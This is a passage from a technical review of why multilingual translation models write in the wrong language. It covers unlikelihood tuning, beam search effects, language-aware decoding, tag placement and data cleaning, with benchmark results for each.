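The method can still work because "have" gets its own penalty when it appears in another sentence under a German tag. After many such examples, the easiest change for the network may be to make all English words less likely under that tag. The usual loss on English→German pairs keeps German words likely. But no example shows a German word following an English prefix, so the model has to combine the effects of both losses to return to German.

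The penalty also applies to tokens that are not specific to any language. An English sentence may share a name, a date or a full stop with its German translation, and UNIONS penalises these too. Training on correct pairs counteracts this for English→German. The data has no correct French→German pairs, so the model would have to transfer the correction from other directions.

Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *A Simple Contrastive Learning Objective for Alleviating Neural Text Degeneration*, criticised unlikelihood training for raising the probability of irrelevant tokens in this way. Their alternative compares each unwanted token directly with the correct one $y$, using the loss $\log(1+\sum_c e^{a_c-a_y})$, which leaves all other logits alone. In their repetition tests with GPT-2, the share of repeated four-word sequences was 51% with the usual loss, 34% with the word-by-word unlikelihood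 loss and 0.8% with theirs. (Their model became much worse at predicting short passages of real text, though.)

This alternative would be hard to apply to mismatched tags because it requires a known correct token. For example, the dataset contains no correct next word for a French source followed by a German tag and three English words. Preference training also needs a correct answer to contrast with the wrong-language one.

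*Straight to the Gradient* (2021) raises a different objection. It argues that when the unwanted token is very probable, the size of the gradient on the correct token grows with the correct token's probability, so training may lower that probability. This isn't convincing, because training reduces the loss, and the gradient that Welleck and colleagues derived always raises the correct token's probability, however large the penalty. The objection also assumes that both losses act at the same step, whereas UNIONS applies them to separate examples.

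### Results on four translation benchmarks

Zan and colleagues tested UNIONS in 40 zero-shot directions. For the first three benchmarks in the table, they trained the baseline for the same number of extra updates without the penalty, so longer training doesn't explain the difference there.

| Benchmark | Off-target ratio, baseline | Off-target ratio, UNIONS | BLEU, baseline | BLEU, UNIONS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
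| IWSLT-4 | 19.2% | 2.5% | 11.9 | 15.9 |
| OPUS-100 | 93.7% | 14.6% | 3.9 | 15.0 |
| WMT-5 | 62.2% | 2.2% | 7.6 | 16.7 |
| TED | 23.2% | 8.4% | 6.2 | 7.5 |

The IWSLT-4 result is as good as this measure can register, since the language identifier flags about the same share of human translations. For OPUS-100, the paper's text gives a gain of 14.6 BLEU, but its table gives 11.1, which matches the scores for the individual directions. (The 14.6 may be a slip, as it is also the off-target ratio after tuning.)

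French→German translation, as in the sentence about the member states, improved on both large datasets. Its off-target ratio fell from 98.7% to 19.9% on OPUS-100 and from 84.5% to 1.0% on WMT-5, and its BLEU score on WMT-5 rose from 5.2 to 22.0. But writing in the right language doesn't guarantee a good translation. On WMT-5, Romanian→German became almost free of language errors but still scored only 7.8 BLEU.

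The reductions were largest for target languages related to English. Chinese→German fell from 98.1% to 0.4%, while German→Chinese fell from 23.3% to 1.2%. Zan and colleagues suggest that the tags of languages close to English were weaker to begin with. The baseline figures fit that explanation, but Chinese→German improved more mostly because it started higher, as both directions ended near zero.

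The TED experiment used a different kind of model, based on mBART50 with small trainable layers called adapters added for each language. Some of its languages had no parallel text, only text in the language itself. UNIONS helped most when the target was one of these. In Spanish-to-Dutch translation, for example, the share of translations in the wrong language fell from 46.3% to 15.4%.

On OPUS-100, UNIONS scored 2.1 BLEU higher on average than an earlier method that regularises the model's representations and gradients during training. But it was ahead in only six of the 12 directions, and one of its largest leads was in Russian→Chinese, where it scored 23.0 against 12.9. The researchers took the earlier method's scores from its paper. Chinese has no spaces between words, so its BLEU score depends heavily on how the scoring program splits the text, and differences in scoring might explain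 part of this gap.

The tuning took only about 2.5 GPU hours on OPUS-100, after 139.6 hours of ordinary training, and 0.8 hours on WMT-5, after 276.1. Average BLEU in the supervised directions changed by no more than 0.2 points on any of the three benchmarks with reported figures.

Tuning for too long harms zero-shot translation. In a run of 10,000 steps on OPUS-100, BLEU peaked at around 2,000 steps and declined after 3,000, though it stayed above the untuned model's score. The off-target ratio fell early and then remained stable, so the later decline did not come from a return of wrong-language output. Zan and colleagues suspect overfitting to the negative examples. The penalty on names, numbers and punctuation could contribute, but they did not test this. Using their separation score, they selected the checkpoint at 2,500 steps, before the decline.

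### Swapped instructions for language models

General-purpose language models usually receive the target language in an instruction, such as "Translate the following sentences from Romanian to English." *Building Accurate Translation-Tailored LLMs with Language Aware Instruction Tuning* (2024), by largely the same team, adapts UNIONS to this setting using Meta's LLaMA model. The team first tuned the model on correct translations, then added examples with the wrong instruction. They gave the unlikelihood penalty a weight of 0.05 and trained for 100 steps.

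The off-target ratio fell from 92.5% to 0.3% on IWSLT and from 41.9% to 12.0% on WMT. For English→Japanese, however, 88.6% of the output was still in the wrong language after tuning.

Zan, Ding and colleagues (2025) repeated the experiments with the newer LLaMA 2 and LLaMA 3 in *Building accurate translation-tailored large language models with language-aware instruction tuning*. This extension is by mostly the same people, so it isn't an independent replication. The baseline in this table is the model after tuning on correct translations only.

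| Model and benchmark | Off-target ratio, baseline | Off-target ratio, with penalty | BLEU, baseline | BLEU, with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 2, IWSLT | 65.0% | 2.6% | 5.1 | 14.7 |
| LLaMA 2, WMT | 29.9% | 5.6% | 19.2 | 24.3 |
| LLaMA 3, IWSLT | 33.7% | 3.2% | 9.6 | 15.9 |
| LLaMA 3, WMT | 19.9% | 1.5% | 22.4 | 26.7 |

English→Japanese was no longer a problem, with its ratio falling from 27.9% to 2.3% on LLaMA 2 and from 17.9% to 1.9% on LLaMA 3. The WMT training data contained only English, German and Chinese, so neither the correct instructions nor the false ones mentioned Japanese. When instructed to translate into Japanese, LLaMA 3 without the penalty translated one English sentence into Chinese and copied another. Success in a language missing from the tuning data probably depends on how well the original model already handles it, which may be why the newer models did better.

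LLaMA 2 had trouble with one French–German direction instead, where 31.7% of the output remained off-target. The paper's text and table differ on which direction this was. The French–German pair accounts for about four-fifths of LLaMA 2's total BLEU gain on WMT. In most of the other directions, the baseline already wrote in the right language, so there was little to improve.

On sentences that the baseline had already translated into the right language, the baseline and the penalised model scored nearly the same on two automatic measures of translation quality. This supports the reading that the penalty changed the output language without otherwise improving the translations. The penalty also slightly lowered average BLEU in the supervised directions, from 28.5 to 28.0 for LLaMA 2 and from 29.3 to 28.9 for LLaMA 3.

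Using a larger model helped only slightly. Without the penalty, the off-target ratio on IWSLT was 57.9% for the 13-billion-parameter version of LLaMA 2 and 65.0% for the 7-billion version. The penalty reduced the larger model's ratio to 2.9%. More varied training data helped more than size did. Adding 52,000 general instructions and answers reduced the smaller model's ratio to 26.3% without the penalty and to 3.1% with it.

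Any penalty weight above 0.02 nearly eliminated off-target output on IWSLT, but larger weights slightly lowered BLEU. This again suggests that too much emphasis on the negative examples harms translation quality.

Swapping whole instructions has a drawback that swapping tags avoids. The researchers replaced each instruction with a different one from the training data, and the replacement can have the wrong source language but the right target language. For example, a Romanian sentence with an English translation could get the instruction "Translate from Dutch to English." The penalty then discourages English output even though the instruction specifies English. The IWSLT data has six translation directions, so two of the five possible false instructions for this pair have this problem. The method still works, but some of what the model learns may concern the source language.

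Simpler changes were sometimes competitive with the penalty. Placing the instruction after the source text gave LLaMA 3 a BLEU score of 16.1 on IWSLT, against 15.9 with the penalty, but a higher off-target ratio (7.2% against 3.2%). On LLaMA 2, the same change left the off-target ratio at 58.2%. The penalty also outperformed a decoding method that contrasts the requested language with others.

### Recovery after a slip, or a better first word?

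All these ratios were measured on translations the models generated from scratch, so they can't show whether a model recovers from a prefix in the wrong language. Suppose a model starts 60% of its zero-shot translations in English, the wrong language, and always continues in the language it started in. If tuning puts the first word in the right language 97% of the time, the off-target ratio falls from 60% to 3%, even if the model still continues every wrong-language prefix in that language.

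In the 2025 paper's example, the model is given a Romanian sentence and an instruction to translate from English to Italian, and it assigns a higher probability to the English "I" than to the Italian "Voglio" as the first word. Lowering the probability of "I" at that position is a useful way to prevent the error, but it is different from getting the model to return to Italian after it has started in English.

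The diagnostic plot for zero-shot directions with an English prefix is also inconclusive. The languages separated after tuning with UNIONS, but the model had just trained on this combination of source, tag and prefix, and the researchers had chosen the checkpoint by how well these same vectors separate. A clear separation was therefore almost guaranteed, and it doesn't show which word the model would write next.

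The penalty probably makes the model less likely to continue in English, even after the first word, because it applies at every position and its gradient is largest where the model is most confident in continuing the wrong language. But it doesn't ensure that the model switches to the requested language.

A model can also reach a low off-target ratio without training on wrong prefixes. The clearest evidence comes from *How Far Can 100 Samples Go?* (Wu, Tan and colleagues, 2024), which trained only on prefixes that matched their tags. It started with an English-centric model of eight languages that had an off-target ratio of 51.8%. Tuning the model on a single sentence, translated into all eight languages and paired in every direction, lowered the ratio to 1.9%. The two-hub models of Wang and colleagues, whose training prefixes also matched their tags, made almost no language errors either.

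Wu and colleagues then varied the content of the tuning data to find out what mattered:

| Tuning data | Off-target ratio |
|---|---|
| None | 51.8% |
| Strings of numbers, the same on both sides | 46.1% |
| Pairs of words from dictionaries | 3.6% |
| 100 sentences in all directions | 0.5% |

The number strings covered every combination of source and target tag but contained no words, and they barely helped. Dictionary words fixed most of the problem. The model apparently needed very few examples linking the tags to actual words in new directions.

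In a larger model with 30 languages besides English, tuning on these examples for a random 10% of the directions improved translation overall about as much as tuning on all of them, so most of the benefit carried over to directions still missing from the data. This reduces the concern that the comparison is unfair because the examples turn zero-shot directions into supervised ones.

UNIONS is also fast. In the LLaMA 2 experiments, the off-target ratio was near zero after about 40 updates with a batch size of eight, or a few hundred examples. That is very little training data for learning to recover from many different mistakes, so both methods probably make better use of the model's existing ability to choose the output language.

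If even one correct translation per direction is available, positive examples look like the better first choice. Wu and colleagues found that such examples also improved translations already in the right language, which the penalty did not do for LLaMA. But the two methods were never compared on the same model, and UNIONS requires no new translations.

A direct test of recovery would tune three copies of the same model, the first with the penalty only on the first word, the second only on later words, and the third on every word. The researcher would then force one, three or ten English words after a German tag and let each copy continue. If the first copy matched the third in free writing but continued in English after the forced words, the low off-target ratios would be due to better first words. If the second and third copies returned to German, the penalty would have taught recovery as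 well.

One could also teach recovery with correct examples. In an English→German pair, one could replace the first few German words in the decoder's input with Dutch ones and still train the model to produce the German words that follow. Unlike the penalty, this would show the model which word should come next after a slip into the wrong language, and it would need only supervised data.

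## How beam search ends up choosing the wrong language

None of the tuning experiments measured how probable German words are once the output contains English. Beam search, the usual way to generate translations, shows some of these probabilities because it follows several candidate translations at once and scores each one.

### Following several translations at once

A program that always picks the most probable next token can miss the most probable sentence, because that sentence may begin with a less probable token. Beam search reduces this risk by keeping the $k$ best partial translations, or beams. At each step it extends all of them by one token and keeps the best $k$ results. With one beam, it always picks the most probable next token.

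The score of a candidate is the logarithm of its probability, which is a sum over its tokens:

$$\log P(y \mid x, \ell) = \sum_t \log P(y_t \mid x, \ell, y_{<t}).$$

Each term is zero or negative, so its size can serve as the token's cost. A token with probability 0.90 costs about 0.1, one with probability 0.61 costs 0.5, and one with probability 0.03 costs 3.5. The candidate with the lowest total cost wins. (Many programs also divide the total by the length of the sentence so that long translations are not at a disadvantage.)

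According to *Analyzing and Improving Cross-lingual Knowledge Transfer for Machine Translation* (2026), most production translation systems use beam search with about 4 to 10 beams. Large language models more often sample words at random, but *Beyond Decoder-only* (2025) found that using five beams improved their translations too, although it slowed decoding.

Widening the beam often makes translations worse, even though a wider search finds more probable sentences. Researchers call this the beam search curse. The effect varies by language. *Assessing the Impact of Typological Features on Multilingual Machine Translation* (2026) found that a wider beam improved NLLB-200's translations from English into roughly half of 124 target languages.

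### More beams, more English

Yang, Lee and Tadepalli (2024), in *Language-Informed Beam Search Decoding for Multilingual Machine Translation*, found that in zero-shot translation the curse is largely a matter of language. They trained a model on English paired with ten other languages and sorted its errors in 12 zero-shot directions, none of which had English as the target:

| Language of the output | 5 beams | 20 beams |
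|---|---|---|
| English | 15.0% | 20.3% |
| Source language | 6.8% | 10.0% |
| Another wrong language | 1.1% | 1.1% |
| All off-target output | 22.9% | 31.3% |

The outputs in the source language were mostly copies of the source sentences. In French→German, their average BLEU score against those sentences was 85.3.

German→French shows how steadily the errors increase with the number of beams:

| Beams | Off-target ratio | BLEU |
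|---|---|---|
| 5 | 23.1% | 17.3 |
| 10 | 31.7% | 16.1 |
| 20 | 41.4% | 14.3 |

The model assigns the same probabilities in all three rows. The extra errors from a wider beam are sentences that the model scores higher than the French translations a narrower beam returns. The narrower beam misses these sentences, so its error count understates how often the model scores the wrong language higher.

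Translation into Romanian was an exception. The off-target ratio from German was 1.6% with five beams and 1.9% with 20, and from Estonian it was about 2% with either. In the encoder study described earlier, only the Romanian and Turkish tags produced tight clusters. But Gujarati→Turkish had an off-target ratio of 36.4% with five beams, so a distinct tag can't fully explain Romanian's low ratios.

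Chat models can show a similar trend. *Understanding and Mitigating Language Confusion in LLMs* (2024) tested Cohere's Command R model with prompts that asked for an answer in a different language from the prompt. The share of answers that passed a line-by-line language check fell from 74.1% with one beam to 68.4% with ten, but the pass rate for individual words rose from 94.9% to 96.7%. A wider beam seems to remove isolated foreign words, which are improbable, while making a complete change of language more likely. When the prompt and answer were in the same language, the line-level rate hardly changed.

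### A French sentence under a German tag

Yang and colleagues printed the candidates step by step for one French→German example, "Nous avons maintenant une excellente relation", which ends a quotation. With five beams the model translated it into German, and with 20 into English. The table gives the cost of each token and the running score for the two translations:

| Step | German token | Cost | Score | English token | Cost | Score |
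|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Wir | 1.10 | −1.10 | We | 3.58 | −3.58 |
| 2 | haben | 0.34 | −1.44 | now | 0.52 | −4.10 |
| 3 | jetzt | 0.78 | −2.22 | have | 0.10 | −4.20 |
| 4 | eine | 0.43 | −2.65 | an | – | – |
| 5 | ausgezeichnete | 1.01 | −3.66 | excellent | 0.60 (steps 4 and 5) | −4.80 |
| 6 | Beziehung | 0.16 | −3.82 | relationship | 0.09 | −4.89 |
| 7 | closing punctuation | 1.91 | −5.73 | closing punctuation | 0.81 | −5.70 |

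The German tag works at the first step, where "Wir" has a probability of 0.33 and "We" only 0.028. But once "We" is in the prefix, the next word is "now" with probability 0.59 or "have" with probability 0.29, so at least 88% of the probability goes to English words even though the tag still specifies German. This is direct evidence that a tag can control the first token and the prefix can then override it.

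After the first token, the rest of the English sentence has a negative log-probability of 2.12, and the rest of the German one has 4.63. The full English sentence scores 0.03 better than the German one, but the search can choose it only if it keeps it long enough. With five beams, the search dropped the English sentence at step 4, where it was at most 0.22 behind the fifth-best candidate. With 20 beams, the search kept it, and one step later it was back among the five best.

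German was still ahead by 1.07 before the last step, the closing punctuation, but lost there partly because it had more acceptable endings. The model divided its probability among several ways of ending the German quotation, and the three best had probabilities of only 0.15, 0.13 and 0.12. The best English ending had 0.44.

Yang and colleagues call the example representative and say that wrong-language continuations generally receive higher probabilities. An earlier measurement supports this claim. In *Understanding and Mitigating the Uncertainty in Zero-Shot Translation*, Wang, Jiao and colleagues (2022) averaged the probability of each token over a set of sentences. In French→German, a zero-shot direction, wrong-language translations had higher probabilities than the correct German ones. In French→English, a supervised direction, the correct translations had higher probabilities.

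But the prefix may not be the only cause. English was the hub language in both studies, so a French source also favours English output. Wang and colleagues gave their model correct German prefixes and found that about 39% of the probability for the next token still went to tokens outside the German vocabulary. The tag and the prefix agreed in that test, so something else, most likely the source, must have shifted probability away from German. Printing the same candidates for a supervised direction would help separate the effect of the prefix from that of the source, but Yang and colleagues printed them only for French→German.

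The tag also keeps some influence after a wrong start. The 172 French sentences that came out in English under the German tag scored 26.9 BLEU against human translations. With an English tag, the same model scored 34.9 on the same sentences, so the German tag made the English worse. In another case, the model copied the French "C'est une très bonne chose" but then translated "dit Jaynes" as "sagt Jaynes", with a German verb.

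### Why an improbable start can win

The first word's penalty matters less as a sentence gets longer. As a simplified illustration, suppose that "We" has a penalty of 3.58, as in the example, that every later English token has a penalty of 0.1, and that every German token has a penalty of 0.5. The last two numbers are invented.

| Tokens so far | Score of the German candidate | Score of the English candidate |
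|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.50 | −3.58 |
| 4 | −2.00 | −3.88 |
| 8 | −4.00 | −4.28 |
| 9 | −4.50 | −4.38 |
| 20 | −10.00 | −5.48 |

The English candidate's score overtakes the German candidate's at the ninth token. A search with one beam would never find the English candidate, because "We" is not the highest-scoring first token. A wider search finds it if it stays in the beam for the first eight steps.

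In this illustration, the tag is quite reliable at the first word. If every start other than "We" leads to German, sampling from the model's probabilities produces German about 97% of the time. Yet beam search can return English for any sentence of at least nine tokens, because the German probability is spread over many translations, while one sentence accounts for almost half of the much smaller English probability. At nine tokens, the best English sentence has a probability of 1.25% and the best German one 1.11%.

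Real models do spread their probability over many translations. Ott, Auli and colleagues (2018), in *Analyzing Uncertainty in Neural Machine Translation*, sampled 10,000 translations of each sentence from an English→French model, and together these covered only 24.9% of the probability. A high off-target ratio with a wide beam is therefore weak evidence that the tag fails to control the first word, because the search can still choose a wrong-language sentence when the tag has made its first word improbable. It is stronger evidence that the tag fails to control the later words, since a wrong-language sentence can win only if the tag doesn't make its continuation improbable.

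### Source copying and noisy training data

Ott and colleagues had already described the same pattern in models with a single language pair and no language tag. In between 1.1% and 2.0% of their training sentence pairs, the target was mostly a copy of the source. Their English→French model gave the first word of a copy a low probability, about equal to the share of copies in the data. After three copied words, it was almost certain to continue copying.

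Wider beams again produced more copies, which made up 2.6% of the output with one beam, 2.9% with five and 3.5% with 20. To test the cause, the researchers took English–German data without copies and replaced randomly chosen translations with copies. Replacing 1% of the translations lowered the score by 3.3 BLEU with 20 beams. With 10% replaced, the score fell by more than half in every setting except the single beam.

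In this case, following the prefix is correct behavior for a model that fits its training data, because a translation there that begins as a copy usually continues as one. Ott and colleagues point out that even a perfect model might return a copy if no single good translation is as probable as copying.

Similar noise teaches multilingual models to ignore the tag. In the six-language dataset of Wang and colleagues, a language identifier flagged 8.5% of the English–German pairs because the target sentence was in the wrong language, usually that of the source. An English→German pair with an English "translation" gives the model a German tag, an English prefix and an English next word. In the toy model of two cues, the loss on such an example is $\log(1+e^{a-b})$, which falls as the prefix weight $b$ rises and the tag weight $a$ falls. Clean data determine only the sum $a+b$, so even a small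 amount of this noise favours the prefix. The unlikelihood penalty on mismatched tags has exactly the opposite effect on the two weights.

Wang and colleagues removed the flagged pairs and retrained. The zero-shot off-target ratio fell from 20.6% to 7.0% with the target tag on the decoder's side, and from 32.1% to 10.0% with the tag on the encoder's side. On OPUS-100 it fell from 92.7% to 45.0%. Noise seems to cause a large part of the problem in these datasets, though much off-target output remained on OPUS-100 after cleaning. Cleaning also reduced the damage from wide beams.

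### Adding a language identifier's score

Ordinary beam search takes no account of language, even though the program knows which one the user requested. Yang and colleagues' remedy, language-informed beam search (LiBS), adds this information through a separate language identifier. It ranks each partial translation by

$$\log P(y_{\le t} \mid x, \ell) + \alpha \log P_{\text{LID}}(\ell \mid y_{\le t}),$$

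where the second term is the identifier's log-probability that the text so far is in the requested language $\ell$, and $\alpha$ is a weight. At each step:

1. The program takes the two most probable continuations of each beam.
2. It turns their tokens back into ordinary text and runs the identifier on it.
3. It sorts the candidates by the combined score and keeps the best $k$.
4. It carries only the translation model's own score to the next step, so that the language penalty doesn't accumulate.

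When enough translations are complete, the program ranks them by the combined score again. In the French example, suppose the identifier gives the finished English sentence a 1% probability of being German and the German sentence a 99% probability. With $\alpha=0.9$, the English score falls from −5.70 to −9.84, while the German score falls only from −5.73 to −5.74.

LiBS reduced the average off-target ratio from 22.9% to 7.7% on the 12 WMT directions and from 65.8% to 25.3% on 12 OPUS-100 directions. Average BLEU rose by 1.1 on WMT and 0.9 on OPUS-100. LiBS also nearly removed the effect of beam width on the output language. With 20 beams, the German→French off-target ratio fell from 41.4% to 1.1%, and BLEU rose from 14.3 to 20.7. For Turkish→Gujarati, 47.2% of the output was still in the wrong language, which the researchers attribute to the small amount of training data for both languages.

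The method needs no retraining, but translation took 7.5 times as long as with ordinary beam search on one processor, and 3.5 times as long when 20 processors shared the language identification. The method also depends on an identifier that has to classify very short texts. In the French example, the identifier labelled a lone quotation mark as English.

LiBS probably does not help a model return to German after a slip. It works by keeping candidates that started in German, and it can only choose among continuations the model already considers likely. After "We now have", the top two are probably both English. If the user or another program forced an English prefix on every beam, all the candidates would receive about the same penalty.

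A cheaper option is to block every token that does not occur in the requested language's training text. Wang and colleagues' version of this reduced the off-target ratio on OPUS-100 from 92.7% to 23.1%, or to 16.4% in combination with cleaner data. It cannot block words that languages share, and a strict limit may also remove useful words. For answers based on retrieved documents, *Language Drift in Multilingual Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) found that a strict block often did worse than a plain instruction, while a mild penalty on foreign tokens did better than either. (Developers have tried masking unwanted tokens in chat models too.)

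### Subtracting the prediction under a wrong tag

Sennrich, Vamvas and Mohammadshahi (2023), in *Mitigating Hallucinations and Off-target Machine Translation with Source-Contrastive and Language-Contrastive Decoding*, use the translation model itself instead of an identifier. Their language-contrastive decoding runs the model with the correct tag and again with wrong ones, then looks for a translation that is probable only under the correct tag. It minimises

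$$-\sum_t \log\Bigl(P(y_t \mid x, \ell, y_{<t}) - \lambda \sum_{\ell' \in C} P(y_t \mid x, \ell', y_{<t})\Bigr).$$

The set $C$ contains the tags for English and the source language, the two most common wrong output languages, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the subtraction.

This should work well at the first word. In the French example, "We" has a probability of 0.028 under the German tag. If its probability under the English tag is 0.40, a weight of 0.1 subtracts 0.04, which is more than 0.028, so "We" drops out. "Wir" would lose almost nothing because it would be improbable under the English and French tags.

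The method has little effect on later words once the prefix, rather than the tag, determines the language. Suppose the prefix is "We now" and the model makes the same prediction under the German and English tags, giving "have" a probability of 0.90. Subtracting a tenth of the English-tag prediction lowers the score for "have" to 0.81. Every other word's score shrinks by the same proportion, so the ranking doesn't change. Like LiBS, the method should therefore be better at preventing a wrong start than at correcting one.

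Sennrich and colleagues tested two multilingual models, M2M-100 and SMaLL-100, on 57 directions. They always combined the method with source-contrastive decoding, which subtracts the prediction for an unrelated source sentence in order to suppress text that has nothing to do with the source. The table gives the number of off-target translations out of 57,684:

| Decoding | M2M-100, English | M2M-100, source language | SMaLL-100, English | SMaLL-100, source language |
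|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 260 | 55 | 54 | 63 |
| Source contrast | 375 | 47 | 78 | 70 |
| Source and language contrast | 88 | 28 | 16 | 21 |

Source contrast alone increased the amount of English, and language contrast more than reversed the increase. But off-target output was rare from the start, at about 0.5% for M2M-100, so the test is weak evidence about models that often write in the wrong language.

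Yang and colleagues object that the method lowers BLEU by 1.1 on well-resourced languages. That is the loss on M2M-100 when both contrasts are used, and source contrast accounts for 0.8 of it. The language contrast does require extra computation, because the model has to make a prediction for each wrong tag as well as the correct one.

Some related methods divide one probability by the other instead of subtracting. *Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2026) warns that this can promote an implausible word if its comparison probability is tiny. Subtraction avoids this error because it never raises a word above its original probability, but it can still remove good words if the weight is too large.

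When Sennrich and colleagues applied the method to Llama 2 Chat, they subtracted the model's prediction under an instruction to "translate" the English sentence into English. Giving the subtracted prediction more weight generally reduced off-target output in English→German, but too much weight hurt translation quality. The score on a version of BLEU rose slightly from 26.7 to 27.0 at a weight of 0.5, then fell to 25.0 at 0.9. The program also began every answer with the English phrase "Sure, here's the translation:", which may have contributed to the off-target output.

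The method failed on a LLaMA model that the team behind *Building Accurate Translation-Tailored LLMs with Language Aware Instruction Tuning* had fine-tuned for translation. With a weight of 0.5, the off-target ratio on WMT fell from 41.9% to 31.4%, but BLEU also fell, from 15.7 to 10.5. On IWSLT, the ratio fell only from 92.5% to 86.1% and BLEU from 0.9 to 0.3. (Unlikelihood tuning of the same model raised BLEU on both.)

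The problem is clearest for English→Czech, where the off-target ratio fell from 22.4% to 5.9% but BLEU also fell, from 14.7 to 2.3. Most of the output was therefore in Czech but no longer a good translation. The baseline used four beams and the contrastive run used one, which could explain a small drop in BLEU but hardly one this large.

A weight of 0.5 may have been too large for this model. Suppose the correct Czech word has a probability of 0.60 under both the correct and the wrong instruction, while a worse word has 0.35 under the correct one and 0.05 under the wrong one. With a weight of 0.5, the correct word scores 0.30 and the worse word 0.325, so the program picks the worse word. With a weight of 0.1, the correct word would win by 0.54 to 0.345.

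## Where the language tag is placed

How often a model writes in the wrong language also depends on where its developers put the tag. A tag in front of the source sentence goes through the encoder, so it can influence every vector the decoder reads. A tag in front of the output goes into the decoder, where it is just the first token of the prefix.

### Four common placements

Suppose a model has to translate "Hello, how are you?" into German. In this table, words in capitals stand for tags:

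| Placement | Encoder text | Decoder text |
|---|---|---|
| Target tag in encoder | GERMAN Hello, how are you? | Hallo, wie geht's? |
| Source tag in encoder, target tag in decoder | ENGLISH Hello, how are you? | GERMAN Hallo, wie geht's? |
| Both tags in encoder | ENGLISH GERMAN Hello, how are you? | Hallo, wie geht's? |
| Both tags in encoder, target tag also in decoder | ENGLISH GERMAN Hello, how are you? | GERMAN Hallo, wie geht's? |

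Google's 2016 system places tags as in the first row, and Meta's M2M-100 places them as in the second. *Language Tags Matter for Zero-Shot Neural Machine Translation* (Wu, Cheng and colleagues, 2021) compared placements on three datasets. In zero-shot directions, putting the target tag in the encoder and omitting the source tag scored up to 8 BLEU higher than the alternatives.

A developer who tests only supervised directions would probably miss this difference. Wicks and Duh (2022), in *The Effects of Language Token Prefixing for Multilingual Machine Translation*, trained models on English paired with Croatian, Estonian, Hungarian, Macedonian and Serbian. In supervised directions, 90–91% of the output was in the right language with either placement. Zero-shot directions looked very different, and the result also depended on how the researchers divided the model's 12 layers between encoder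 and decoder:

| Encoder layers | Decoder layers | Correct language, target tag in encoder | Correct language, target tag in decoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | 63% | 0.1% |
| 8 | 4 | 52% | 0.2% |
| 6 | 6 | 54% | 2% |
| 4 | 8 | 57% | 5% |
| 2 | 10 | 25% | 16% |

The decoder tag worked better with more decoder layers, and the encoder tag did worst with only two encoder layers. A tag may need several layers to affect the vectors around it.

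### Drifting into English or copying the source

The most detailed comparison is in *LCS*, where Sun, Liu and colleagues trained a model with each of the four placements on OPUS-100 and tested it in 30 zero-shot directions. They then removed the training pairs whose target text was in the wrong language and trained the models again. Each cell gives the share of output before and after this cleaning:

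| Placement | Correct language | Source language | English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target tag in encoder | 44.38% → 81.64% | 38.71% → 2.51% | 3.62% → 3.17% |
| Source tag in encoder, target tag in decoder | 14.09% → 28.78% | 0.44% → 0.38% | 72.46% → 57.55% |
| Both tags in encoder | 2.15% → 36.06% | 3.71% → 6.96% | 81.96% → 39.40% |
| Both tags in encoder, target tag also in decoder | 55.99% → 25.83% | 7.22% → 0.69% | 12.08% → 52.40% |

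The remaining output was in other languages. Before cleaning, the four models scored within 0.4 BLEU of each other in supervised directions, so once again models that fit the training data equally well behaved very differently outside it.

The two most widely used placements fail in different ways. When asked to translate "Wie sind sie durch die Sicherheitskontrolle gekommen?" into French, the model with the encoder tag repeated the German sentence, while the model with the decoder tag wrote "How'd they get through the security?" in English.

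In the last row of the table, cleaning the data unexpectedly made the model produce the right language much less often. Before cleaning, 55.99% of the output was in the right language, but much of it was badly translated, with a BLEU score of only 4.23 compared with 7.29 for the encoder tag. Chance may be part of the explanation, since Gu and colleagues found that zero-shot results can vary a lot between training runs.

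To see when the language changed, Sun and colleagues identified the language of each five-word stretch of output from the models trained on cleaned data. With the decoder tag, the share of stretches in the requested language fell by about 20 percentage points over the sentence, and the share in English rose by about as much. With the encoder tag, the share in the requested language stayed much steadier.

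A plausible reason is how the decoder uses attention, the operation by which each position draws on the vectors of other positions. A decoder tag shares the decoder's self-attention with the prefix. If the model spread that attention evenly, the tag would receive half of it after one word of output and a twentieth after 19. The decoder draws on the encoder's vectors through a separate attention step, and the number of those vectors doesn't change as the output grows.

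But the share of output in the correct language can fall even if the tag doesn't weaken. Suppose the model has a constant 1% chance of slipping into English at each word and never returns. After 20 words, 18% of the translations that began in the correct language would be in English. The comparison therefore shows that a model with an encoder tag slips less often or returns more often, but it doesn't show that the decoder tag weakens with each word.

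The drift accounts for only part of the failure. With the decoder tag, 57.55% of the translations were in English, more than a 20-point rise over the sentence could produce. Many were probably in English from the first few words, so the tag was often too weak at the start as well.

### What wrong-language pairs teach a model

With the tag in the encoder, cleaning the training data alone raised accuracy from 44.38% to 81.64%, so wrong-language training pairs greatly reduce accuracy. Wang and colleagues found that such pairs made up 5.8% of a six-language subset of OPUS-100. In almost all of them, the target text was in the source language, and about half of those targets were exact copies of the source sentence.

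As the previous section explained, such pairs teach a model to follow the prefix over the tag, because the next word is in the prefix's language, not the tag's. Zero-shot directions probably suffer most because they have no correct examples to outweigh the noise. English-centric training data contains no French sentences with German translations, but it does contain French sentences copied under an English tag and English sentences copied under a German tag. Copying a French sentence under a German tag combines these two patterns.

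Wang and colleagues also removed each kind of noise separately:

| Pairs removed | Off-target ratio, target tag in encoder | Off-target ratio, target tag in decoder |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.1% | 20.6% |
| Other text in the source language | 31.1% | 15.0% |
| Exact copies | 12.3% | 14.0% |
| Both | 10.0% | 7.0% |

Exact copies caused most of the harm to the model with the encoder tag. They are also why this model initially did worse here than the one with the decoder tag, contrary to the results on the full OPUS-100. On a second six-language dataset with much less noise, the encoder tag did better, with an off-target ratio of 22.5% against 37.8% for the decoder tag, so no placement is best on every dataset.

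Cleaning mostly lowered the probability of the first few words of a wrong-language translation. This suggests that it works mainly by preventing wrong starts, and it may help less once a model has already started in the wrong language.

Removing noisy pairs can also remove good ones. Sun and colleagues found that cleaning lowered the supervised score of the model with the encoder tag from 24.72 to 22.81 BLEU. They attribute the drop to the language identifier, which is less accurate for languages with little data and so discards correct translations. Wang and colleagues saw no such loss, but they tested only six well-resourced languages.

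### Adding the tag in the upper encoder layers

Sun and colleagues suspected that a target tag in the encoder's lower layers gets mixed up with features of the source language, which might explain why placing the tag there encourages copying. They measured how similar the encoder's vectors were for a sentence and its translation. The similarity rose from the first layer to the fifth, then fell in the sixth, which was the last. They concluded that the lower layers make languages more alike and the top layer separates them again according to the target language.

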